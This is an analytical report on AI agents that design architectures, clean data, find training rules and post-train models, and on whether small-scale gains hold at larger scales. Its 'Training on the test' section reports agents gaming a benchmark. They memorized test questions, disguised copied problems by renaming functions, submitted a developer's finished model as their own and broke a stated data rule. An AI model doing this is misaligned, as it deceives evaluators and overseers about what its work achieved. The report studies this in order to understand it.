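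ASI-ARCH's finalists may not be better than DeltaNet for the same money. Liu and colleagues report that the finalists train more slowly and need more memory. A laboratory could have spent the extra time training DeltaNet on more text. Xu and colleagues add that ASI-ARCH designs the attention mechanism but cannot write optimized kernels for it, so nobody knows whether the new designs could run as fast as the best human ones. This is a serious limitation because the purpose of linear attention is to save computation.

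### How new the designs are

All five finalists keep DeltaNet's memory, add other paths beside it, such as filters over nearby tokens and a direct copy of the input, and use gates to set how much each path contributes. FusionGatedFIRNet differs mainly in its gates. In most such designs, the paths' shares must add up to 100 percent, so more of one path means less of another. FusionGatedFIRNet sets each gate separately, so it can use nearby and distant text fully at the same time. Most of the 105 designs have "Gate", "Fusion" or "Router" in their names.

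The team also traced the ideas behind all 1,773 designs and found that 51.7 percent came from the collection of human papers, 38.2 percent came from the system's own earlier experiments, and 10.1 percent were new. Among the 105 winners, the share from earlier experiments rose to 44.8 percent, and the share of new ideas fell to 6.6 percent. These figures fit poorly with a comparison to a move that no expert had foreseen, but they don't make the designs worthless, since human researchers also build mostly on earlier work.

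The instructions left little room for a different kind of network. They ruled out standard attention, fixed the width of the model and the inputs and outputs of the layer, and required the new code to keep the name DeltaNet. The final comparison doesn't include an ordinary Transformer, so the finalists may be good linear attention designs and still be worse than the architecture they are meant to replace.

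In the current version, the team tested whether the improvements carry over to three other linear designs with 340 million parameters. The average rose from 47.84 to 48.19 for Mamba2 and from 47.67 to 47.81 for HGRN2. For GLA, the weakest of the three, it rose two points to 47.60, still below the unchanged Mamba2.

The team ran the search twice more with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for 120 results each. The best fitness, before the division by three, was 2.52 in one run and 2.43 in the other, so the search seems to behave similarly each time. In another run, GPT-5.5, rather than people, chose the research papers, and the best fitness was 2.55. These runs support the method, but fitness includes the judge's subjective rating, and repeating the search doesn't test whether the five finalists would keep their lead if retrained.

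*ASI-Evolve* doesn't provide that test either, because it reports the same 1,773 rounds and results. It says the 1.3-billion-parameter models were trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, and neither paper explains the difference. ASI-ARCH's code and designs are public, but no outside group seems to have published a replication.

### The same loop for data and reinforcement learning

ASI-Evolve applies ASI-ARCH's loop to two other parts of the training stack. In the first, a language model wrote rules for cleaning academic texts, such as which web page leftovers to delete and which formulas to keep. A trial took very little compute because the evaluator didn't train anything. Another language model looked at 50 documents before and after cleaning and scored each pair from 1 to 10.

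The team trained models with 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens each, only at the end. The model trained on the original texts averaged 40.17 percent on 18 tests, and the one trained on the cleaned texts averaged 44.13 percent. That 3.96-point gain is four times the gain from the best architecture. The cleaned texts also outperformed DCLM, a well-known dataset made by people, which scored 42.42 percent.

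Four multiple-choice tests account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain. On each, the model trained on the original texts did little better than guessing. On MMLU, which offers four answers per question, it scored 27.49 percent, compared with 46.13 for the model trained on the cleaned texts. The second model may have learned more facts, or it may have learned how to answer questions in this format. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, where the score fell from 65.32 to 62.21.

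For reinforcement learning, ASI-Evolve started from GRPO, a common method in which a model writes several answers to the same problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Over 300 rounds, it searched for better ways to turn scores into weight changes, testing candidates on a 4-billion-parameter model and the promising ones on a 14-billion-parameter model. One new rule compares each answer with every other answer in the group instead of with the average. It also randomly ignores some of the most influential tokens so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on a few keywords.

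The best candidate scored 80.0 percent on a set of competition problems, against 67.5 percent for GRPO. Scores on this set move in steps of 2.5 points, so the difference is probably five questions out of 40. On the much larger OlympiadBench, the gain was 5.04 points. Some of the improvement is probably luck, since the team picked the best of many candidates, but five points on the larger test would matter to a laboratory.

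### Searching whole networks

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that searches more widely than ASI-ARCH. Its language models can redesign the entire block that a network repeats from layer to layer, not only its attention. Genesys stores each block as a tree of smaller units. An agent can replace one unit, combine units from two designs (such as Mamba2 and GPT), or write a block from scratch.

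In Genesys, one agent proposes a change to an architecture and another reviews it critically. Other agents then write the code one unit at a time, and a program checks each unit before they continue. This raised the share of valid designs by about 86 percentage points compared with asking a language model for the whole block at once. To save compute, Genesys trains many designs with 14 million parameters and fewer at each larger size, up to 350 million.

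Genesys produced 1,162 new designs and fully tested 1,062 of them by pre-training. The best did better than comparable Transformer and Mamba2 models on six of nine common tests. ASI-ARCH's final results did not include a comparison with a Transformer. But a new design that was only as good as a baseline would still beat it on at least six of nine tests about a quarter of the time by chance. Beating several baselines at once by chance is less likely, though choosing from a thousand designs makes it more likely.

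### When the agent runs out of ideas

Jeong and colleagues found that language models propose good architectures quickly and then stop improving. Their system, AgentNAS, therefore switches to a conventional search at that point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first tries up to 160 complete designs. It then divides the best one into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, which allows about 10¹⁸ combinations. An evolutionary search tests up to 160 of them. Older architecture searches also combined parts from a list, but in AgentNAS a language model writes the list.

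Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, most of them unrelated to language. It beat all published baselines, including designs by experts, on 11 tasks. The language model's first design alone was enough to do so on 10. The second phase helped most on a task with images projected onto a sphere, where it cut the error from 45.08 to 38.71 percent, and it didn't help on two others. All the networks had to fit on a graphics chip with 11 gigabytes of memory, and the main results come from one run per task. Some weaker language models couldn't write a usable list of alternatives.

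*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the language model from getting stuck. The system starts without any design and builds a family tree of complete networks. It judges each design by its best descendants, averaging only the top scores in the family. Suppose a family has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the system counts the top half. The family's value is 0.85, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.53. Bold ideas that fail therefore don't count against a family that also produces good designs. If the system used only the best score, one lucky result could decide where the search continues.

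In a controlled comparison, this rule did better than both alternatives. EvoTreeNAD's best networks misclassified 2.05 percent of the images in CIFAR-10 and 15.09 percent in CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures. They also beat the strongest listed baselines on six sets of medical images. AgentNAS misclassified 15.50 percent on CIFAR-100, but with different training rules. The EvoTreeNAD results show that a language model can build good image classifiers without a starting design, but Yu and colleagues didn't test the method on language models.

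*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), from University College Dublin, is the most detailed record of an agent getting stuck. The researchers gave one agent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours to improve an unusual image model. The model's attention relates different features of the whole image to each other, whereas normal designs relate different places in the image. The researchers chose this problem because the agent couldn't just copy a published recipe.

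The agent tested about 100 ideas, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 69.67 to 96.59 percent, but four-fifths of that gain came from its first idea, adding a feed-forward layer. Every Transformer has such layers, so the agent had mainly fixed a weak starting point. Progress soon stalled, and of 29 ideas in a row, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points.

The researchers then gave the agent access to scientific papers and told it that it could change code as well as settings. The share of ideas that changed the code rose from 5 to 76 percent. Because the researchers did both at once, they can't say which mattered more.

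The last phase used ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. By then, the researchers had told the agent to be bolder and had listed five directions as examples, and it tried versions of all five. Two of its 18 ideas worked. Together they raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent, or about 130 more correct answers on the 50,000 test images. The larger gain came from Linformer, a published linear attention method, and the improved model had 20 percent more parameters.

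After that success, the agent tried five small variations of the same idea, and all of them failed. It repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small change. Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame their own procedure, which, like autoresearch, kept a change only if it improved the result. This rule rejects ideas that make the model worse at first or work only in combination with others. The agent also avoided bold ideas for some time after one had failed, which the rule doesn't explain.

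Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that their agent works more like "a well-read research assistant" than a source of new mechanisms. They caution that they studied only one run of one agent on one problem, and that no human researcher worked on the same problem with the same budget.

No language model in these studies gained the kind of ability that separates today's agents from BERT. The largest model trained from scratch had 3 billion parameters and was used to test cleaner data. The largest language model with a new architecture had 1.3 billion, about one three-hundredth of the 379 billion parameters in the K2-Horizon flagship.

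| System | What the language model could change | Largest model trained | Baseline | Best reported gain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | The attention layer of DeltaNet | 1.3 billion parameters | DeltaNet and Mamba2 | 0.97 points over DeltaNet, 0.63 over Mamba2 | Linear attention only; slower training and more memory |
| Genesys | The whole repeated block | 350 million | Transformer and Mamba2 | Ahead on 6 of 9 tests | Small models only |
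| ASI-Evolve | Attention layer, data cleaning, reinforcement learning rule | 3 billion from scratch; 14 billion in post-training | DeltaNet, uncleaned data, GRPO | 0.97 points, 3.96 points, up to 12.5 points | Architecture results are ASI-ARCH's; no optimized kernels |
| AgentNAS | The whole network, then a list of parts for a conventional search | Whatever fits in 11 gigabytes | Expert designs and earlier search methods | Best on 11 of 17 tasks | Mostly one run per task; weaker language models can fail |
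| EvoTreeNAD | The whole network, without a starting design | Classifiers for small pictures and medical images | Earlier search methods | Errors of 2.05 percent (CIFAR-10) and 15.09 percent (CIFAR-100), lower than the baselines | Image classification only |
| Agent of Safdar and Saadeldin | An image model without spatial attention, and its training settings | 26.6 million | The agent's own earlier design | 0.26 points on ImageNet | One run; no human comparison |

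## Whether gains found in small models survive in large ones

Each of ASI-ARCH's five finalists took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and the K2 flagship took nearly 20,000 times as much. The published results don't show whether the finalists' small lead over DeltaNet would grow, hold steady or disappear over that distance. The same gap affects the claim that AI systems will design a qualitatively more capable architecture, one that can do a kind of task the older design can't do at any affordable budget. That claim rests on four premises:

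1. Such architectures exist.
2. AI systems can propose them.
3. Small experiments can reveal them.
4. Someone can afford to confirm them at full scale.

All four conditions have to hold for the same design. If a laboratory rejects an excellent architecture because it does poorly in a small-scale test, the laboratory gets no benefit from it.

### Whether such architectures exist

The move from LSTMs to Transformers is the best evidence that gains found in small models survive in large ones. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can directly access every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The compute exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. With these exponents, the Transformer's compute saving over an equally good LSTM grows by a factor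 of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If both trends hold up to the compute used for the K2 flagship, an LSTM would need more than 20,000 times as much compute as a Transformer. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that much compute would cost over $70 billion. By this estimate, the Transformer is qualitatively more capable than the LSTM, because nobody could afford an LSTM that matched it.

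Most other improvements had far smaller effects. Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components one at a time. Moving a normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, had the largest effect, equivalent to 87 percent more compute. Using the optimizer AdamW instead of plain gradient descent was equivalent to 67 percent more compute, a newer way of encoding word positions to 44 percent, and a newer activation function to 17 percent. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

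When the researchers undid four of these changes together, they expected the older design to need 3.55 times the compute, but it needed only 1.33 times. The older design's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so years of refinement by many researchers had hardly changed the exponent.

The team estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 by extending its curves to the compute budgets of 2023. The result was a factor of 3,360, made up of 352 for the move to Transformers, 3.7 for Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 for all the constant gains. Because these factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms. By that measure, scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain, and the Transformer alone for 72 percent.

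These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one 60,000th of the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs.

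*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives architecture a smaller role, based on an experiment with small models. Patel and Han combined a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a text collection from each year, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

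But Patel and Han warn that runs this small would miss many gains that depend on scale. They also argue that model research mainly contributed by making large runs possible, since it prevented failures that small models never have.

Mixture-of-experts layers, which the K2 flagship uses, may be a second architecture, besides the Transformer, whose gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant gain of about 2 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies, one that found a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

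#### A limit that more compute cannot remove

Linear attention provides an example that doesn't depend on fitted curves. Suppose a model reads a string of zeros and ones and must say, after each digit, whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. Now give DeltaNet a long string of ones. Every token is the same, so the key, the value v and the update strength β are the same at every step. If the memory returns r for that key (again of length 1), then after the next token it returns

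(1 − β)r + βv

Because β is between 0 and 1, r moves towards v and never past it. A chip stores numbers with limited precision, so at some point r stops changing. The next layer then receives the same input at every step, so it settles too, as does every layer above it. From then on the network gives the same answer to every token, although the correct answer keeps alternating. Adding parameters or layers can only delay this.

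The limit goes away if β can be as large as 2. With β = 2 and v = 0, each one turns r into −r, so the sign of r records whether the count is odd or even.

This proves that a small design change can do what no amount of compute can, but not that the change matters to anyone. Few users will ever ask a model to count the ones, and an agent that can run code can do it with one line of Python. To support the first premise fully, a new architecture would have to remove a limit on work people care about, and mathematics can't show that such an architecture remains to be found.

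### Whether AI systems can propose them

Doubling the range of β is a tiny edit, and any of the language models in the previous section could have written it. They can also write whole networks from scratch, which is a big advance over older methods. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) describes one such method, an evolutionary search at Google that built language models out of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Of the random programs as long as a Transformer, 78 percent became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search worked only when it started from copies of the Transformer.

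The changes AI systems propose are much less adventurous than those they could write. Few of the ideas behind ASI-ARCH's winning designs were new, and Prime Intellect's agents came up with no fundamentally new optimizer. If the next advance as important as the Transformer requires an idea that isn't in the literature, these results give little reason to expect it from such systems.

Before 2017, researchers had added attention to recurrent networks such as LSTMs. The decisive step in creating the Transformer that year was to remove the recurrence and keep the attention. A system that only recombines and deletes known parts could in principle have taken that step.

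The search would also have had to keep the result, and the searches described so far discard most designs that don't quickly beat their baseline, so their output is weak evidence about the quality of the discarded ideas. An agent may have poor ideas, or good ones that its evaluator can't detect.

### Whether small experiments can reveal them

Researchers faced this problem long before they used AI agents. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase and tested them with the same training settings. The baseline model had 223 million parameters. Most of the changes didn't help, although each had appeared to in the paper that proposed it.

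Many of the changes that did help were minor. SwiGLU, the newer activation function in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Other successful designs used more parameters or computation, or came from the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an evolutionary search in 2019, ended with a loss of 1.863, worse than the ordinary Transformer it was meant to improve. It used about 11 percent less computation per step but ran more slowly.

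The team checked whether it had treated the new designs unfairly. It wrote to the developers of 12 techniques, and the six who replied confirmed that the team's versions were correct. It also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and neither matched the baseline.

This study tested whether a gain survives in another team's code, though it is often used as a warning about scale. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing scale. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent tested 19 mostly newer modifications in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and some of them again in models with 3 billion. They scored the models on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

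At 1.2 billion parameters, only two modifications were clearly better than the baseline once the team had corrected for testing so many:

- Softpick gives zero weight to any token that would otherwise receive less than an average share of attention. It gained 0.9 percentage points.
- HybridNorm rearranges the normalization steps. It gained 0.7 points.

HybridNorm had been one of the two best modifications, but it failed when the model was made two and a half times larger, at 3 billion parameters. The team trained it three times with the same settings as before, and each time the numbers in the network grew out of control between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Softpick still beat the baseline, but five other modifications had overtaken it.

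All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Results at 1.2 billion parameters therefore predicted fairly well which changes would help at 3 billion, though not which would help most. However, the team trained the larger baseline only once, and if that run scored low by chance, all seven modifications look better than they are.

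Zhao and colleagues also found that the loss can be misleading among models of the same size. Replacing the usual attention formula with a simpler one, sigmoid attention, raised the loss by 2.4 percent but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. An agent that saw only the loss would have rated the change as slightly worse than the original.

#### What machine searches found at small scale

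The search that produced Primer, run on models with about 35 million parameters, found some changes that held up in larger models and some that didn't. The search tried about 25,000 programs, spending an average of 1.1 hours on each. Most of the benefit came from two edits. The first squares the output of ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The second adds small filters that mix each token's queries, keys and values with those of the two tokens before it.

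David So and colleagues reported that a 500-million-parameter version of Primer, a Transformer variant found by automated search, matched T5, an established Google design, with 4.2 times less compute. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched a Transformer similar to one of the GPT-3 models with a third of the compute. They also claimed that the savings grow with the size of the training run, which would make Primer an example of a scale-dependent gain.

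The search had also made one part of the network much wider. This helped a lot at 35 million parameters but less in larger models, so the researchers left it out of the version they recommend. They also dropped a change that multiplied some values by −1.12, which made no difference. The evaluator alone could not have determined which of these edits to keep, because it tested only small models.

Squared ReLU did reasonably well when Zhao and colleagues tested it against a modern baseline with SwiGLU. It gained 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters, which could be luck given the number of tests, and 0.9 points at 3 billion. This gives some support to an idea that a machine found at a much smaller scale, but the gains seem too small to reflect a fourfold saving. The filters, which the team didn't test, may account for some of the difference, and T5 was also a weaker baseline.

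Google researchers used a similar search to find an optimizer, Lion, which *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) introduced. Its rule is shorter than AdamW's:

w ← w − η (sign(c) + λw)

Here c combines the current gradient with m, the running average of earlier gradients. Its sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay every parameter moves by the same amount. As *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) points out, Lion saves memory because it doesn't need v, AdamW's second running average. For the K2 flagship, leaving out v would free about 1.5 terabytes at four bytes per parameter.

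The researchers who discovered the Lion optimizer said a main difficulty was the large gap between the small tasks used in the search and the real tasks. They reported that Lion works well across different architectures and datasets. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, still advises testing such discoveries especially carefully at several model sizes, because the search tasks may not resemble full-scale training closely enough.

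*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning the settings of each. Earlier papers had claimed that various new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In this comparison, the best were 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. All of the fastest, including Muon from the nanoGPT speedrun, multiply the gradients by matrices, unlike Lion.

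If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate, it would soon be gone. But the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are far larger models, still chose Muon. Even a 10 percent saving is worth having on a run that costs millions, and the retest doesn't show what happens beyond 1.2 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues also found that an optimizer that trailed another partway through a run sometimes overtook it late in training, as the learning rate fell. An agent that stops unpromising runs early could therefore discard the better optimizer.

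Small experiments seem to be a decent way to find modest improvements that still help in models a few times larger. They are a much worse way to predict how large a gain will be, and they could miss a design that only becomes better at a scale nobody tried.

### A learning rule that did transfer

The best counterexample is DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning system from Google DeepMind that Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It discovers the rule by which an agent learns from experience, which people normally write themselves. It does this by automatically adjusting the rule so that agents using it get better results.

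A version called Disco57 scored 13.86 on a collection of Atari games, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blogger's summary of the paper. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Earlier rules designed by people scored lower.

More important here, the rule also worked on three benchmarks that the search had not used: ProcGen, whose levels a program generates; Crafter, a survival game; and NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. A second version, Disco103, found by searching over a more varied set of environments, performed even better.

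In Google DeepMind's *disco rl*, the new rule has agents make predictions about large rewards in the near future and about how uncertain their own next choices will be. The company calls the meaning of these predictions novel, so the search apparently did more than tune a familiar formula.

DiscoRL is some evidence that machine-made discoveries can work beyond the task that produced them. The rule it discovered improved when the search covered more kinds of environment, which suggests that broader searches could help discoveries transfer. An architecture search could similarly test every design at several sizes and favor those whose advantage grows with size.

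A learning rule's success on new games is weaker evidence about language models. A new game tests whether the rule works on another task, but an architecture found in small models has to work with thousands of times more compute. All the benchmarks were games, where a program can produce endless experience and an exact score. A learning rule is also easier to carry over than an architecture, since developers can apply it without redesigning the network.

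Methods for training language models may not transfer as well. For example, the weak-supervision methods that Anthropic's agents found did not carry over cleanly to production-size models. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, so it may work badly or not at all below a certain size. In that case, experiments on very small models would miss a good method.

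### Whether anyone can afford to confirm them

A rough measurement of a scaling exponent costs very little. Gundlach and colleagues needed about 12 hours on eight older chips for each scaling run, a series of models of increasing size, which comes to about $240 at $2.50 per chip-hour. ASI-ARCH's first 1,773 experiments cost around $25,000. Measuring an exponent for every one of those designs, at $240 each, would have cost about $430,000.

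But these measurements would end near 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A laboratory might run a more convincing test by training models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. For the invented designs in the earlier table, with exponents of 0.15 and 0.18, the new design's reducible loss would be 13 percent lower than the old one's at 10²⁰ FLOP and 24 percent lower at 10²². If the gain were constant, the difference would stay at 13 percent.

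By the original Chinchilla formula, that growth from 13 to 24 percent corresponds to a difference of about 0.05 in loss at the largest size. When Narang and colleagues repeated the early part of their baseline run, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.005, so the laboratory could easily detect the effect. Suppose it trains each design six times at each size, to try several learning rates and repeat the best one. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run with 10²² FLOP costs about $17,000, and the whole test would cost about $230,000, or 6 percent of the price of one K2 flagship run.

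A smaller difference would be much harder to confirm. In Gundlach and colleagues' study, the exponents of the older and newer Transformers differ by 0.004. Over the same range of compute, that would change the loss by only about 0.008, which a laboratory could easily mistake for noise unless it repeated the runs many more times.

The exponent was measured up to 10²² FLOP, and the K2 flagship took about 200 times that much compute to train. The largest runs today take about 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a policy proposal that Forethought discusses, which is 10,000 times the measured limit. HybridNorm broke down over a much smaller increase in scale. Confirming that a new design's gains hold in a large model requires training a large model with it.

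A single training run costs about $1.7 million at 10²⁴ FLOP and $170 million at 10²⁶. For a leading laboratory, the extra cost can be much lower, because it was going to train a new model anyway and can use this one if the design works. If the design fails, the laboratory loses the money and several months, which is a good reason to prefer a trusted design. It can reduce the risk by increasing model size in steps and stopping as soon as a problem appears.

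The main difficulty is choosing which designs to test this way. Running the $230,000 test on all 1,773 of ASI-ARCH's designs would cost about $200 million, even if the laboratory tested the baseline only once. It would therefore have to choose candidates using smaller tests, which can miss gains that appear only at larger scale.

With more compute for each experiment, an agent needs less judgment to recognize a good design. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. But this argument applies mainly to companies that can afford such large experiments, and it doesn't cover designs whose advantage appears only at scales still out of reach.

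A company that had confirmed that an AI-designed architecture works in large models might not announce it. Few developers describe their models as fully as the K2 team does, and the "Secret Sauce" study suggests that some developers have valuable private methods. Google, for example, hasn't said whether Gemini uses any of the new neural network building blocks that it credits to AlphaEvolve.

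## Agents that train other models or rewrite their own code

A laboratory can make its next model more capable by improving post-training, without a new architecture, and AI agents can already do some of that work. An agent can change another model's weights by training it, and a model can change its own weights by writing data that it is then trained on. An agent can also rewrite its scaffold, the code that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, without changing any weights.

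A laboratory that pre-trains a successor model usually starts from random weights, so changes to the old model's weights don't carry over. Changes to training methods and scaffolds can last longer because they are code, which engineers can reuse with the next model if it still helps.

### Ten hours to post-train a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can post-train a model without human help. An agent receives a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and one benchmark to improve it on. It has internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip, but gets no starter code, training data or settings. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the evaluator or submit a different model. The test pairs each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

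In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks on which the model initially scored zero. The agent collected about 203,000 training examples and filtered out those that resembled the test. After almost six hours, the training run hit a time limit when it was 38 percent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file and reached a score of 28.7 percent. A final training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 percent. The whole attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, not counting the chip.

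In the first published results, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of 23.2 percent. The base models averaged 7.5 percent without post-training, and the versions post-trained by their developers averaged 51.1 percent. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9 percent for the best agent. These averages give more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' post-training produced smaller gains, so a point on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

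Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues also gave the untrained models a few worked examples in the prompt, which alone raised the average to 18.1 percent. The models Opus 4.6 trained did far better than these prompted models only on BFCL, which tests tool calls, scoring 75.9 percent against 1.7. They scored lower on GSM8K (41.0 against 45.0), HumanEval (24.7 against 31.5), and AIME (5.0 against 5.1). Apart from tool calls, ten hours of training worked about as well as adding examples to the prompt.

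Newer agents have come closer to matching the developers' results. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports the scores below for Qwen3-4B, one of the base models, which averages 4.5 percent before any further training.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
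| BFCL (tool calls) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closes about four-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version. GPT-5.5, the previous generation, averages 27.5 percent when tested the same way, nine points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol.

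However, the scores in the developer's column come from a single model, while each agent trained a separate copy for each benchmark. A copy trained for ten hours on tool calls may have become worse at everything else, and its benchmark score wouldn't show it. The developers also had to make their models safe, conversational and able to work in many languages, which took thousands of chip-hours. The agents' results are impressive given how much less compute they used, but a developer couldn't release seven specialized models as the successor to one general model.

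The agents also chose their methods conservatively. They were free to use any kind of training, but nearly always used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3 percent of its tasks. Agents mostly rewrote the same training script, up to ten times, with different data and settings. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth hour.

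#### Training on the test

A language model judge checked each run's code and data for cheating. If it found any, the run received the untrained model's score. As Rank and colleagues tested more agents, the judge raised 23 flags for contamination (test questions in the training data), all for runs by five agents. Opus 4.6, the best agent in the first results, received the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs.

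MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorize them. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from HumanEval into its training data and, in one case, renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's finished one. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but it did so hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context window.

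Some of the contamination may have been accidental. The public BFCL dataset has a part labeled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used it. This casts some doubt on the benchmark's most quoted result, in which the same agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on BFCL, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. The judge must have passed that run, because flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, but Rank and colleagues concede that the judge can miss cases. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 93.5 percent with a different base model, which makes it more plausible that agents really can beat developers at this one skill.

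### Looking for a training method

In Anthropic's study of weak supervision, agents looked for a training method that others could reuse, whereas an agent that delivers a finished model improves only that model. The agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two researchers. The task is a stand-in for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people.

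The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's score, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score at full capability. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a PGR of 0.23 means the student scores 64.6, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4.

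According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, both from the Qwen family. The two researchers spent their week improving four promising methods from earlier work. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, each copy had its own workspace and access to a shared forum and a server that scored its attempts. Each started from a deliberately vague direction. Together they worked for 800 hours over five days, at a cost of $22 an hour, or about $18,000 in total.

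The comparison is closer to one of equal cost than of equal effort. The agents had several times as many working hours as the two researchers, but two weeks of a researcher's time could easily cost a company as much as the agents did. More important for training a successor, the best method did not carry over cleanly to production-size models. The agents had optimized for one pair of small models and could check their score as often as they liked, which makes it easy to find a method that depends on details of that pair. Anthropic also reports that the agents found ways to cheat that the team had not expected. It concludes that the hardest part of such research is now designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting.

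A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), tested transfer more thoroughly. Agents searched for data and training methods that would reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one used in the search.

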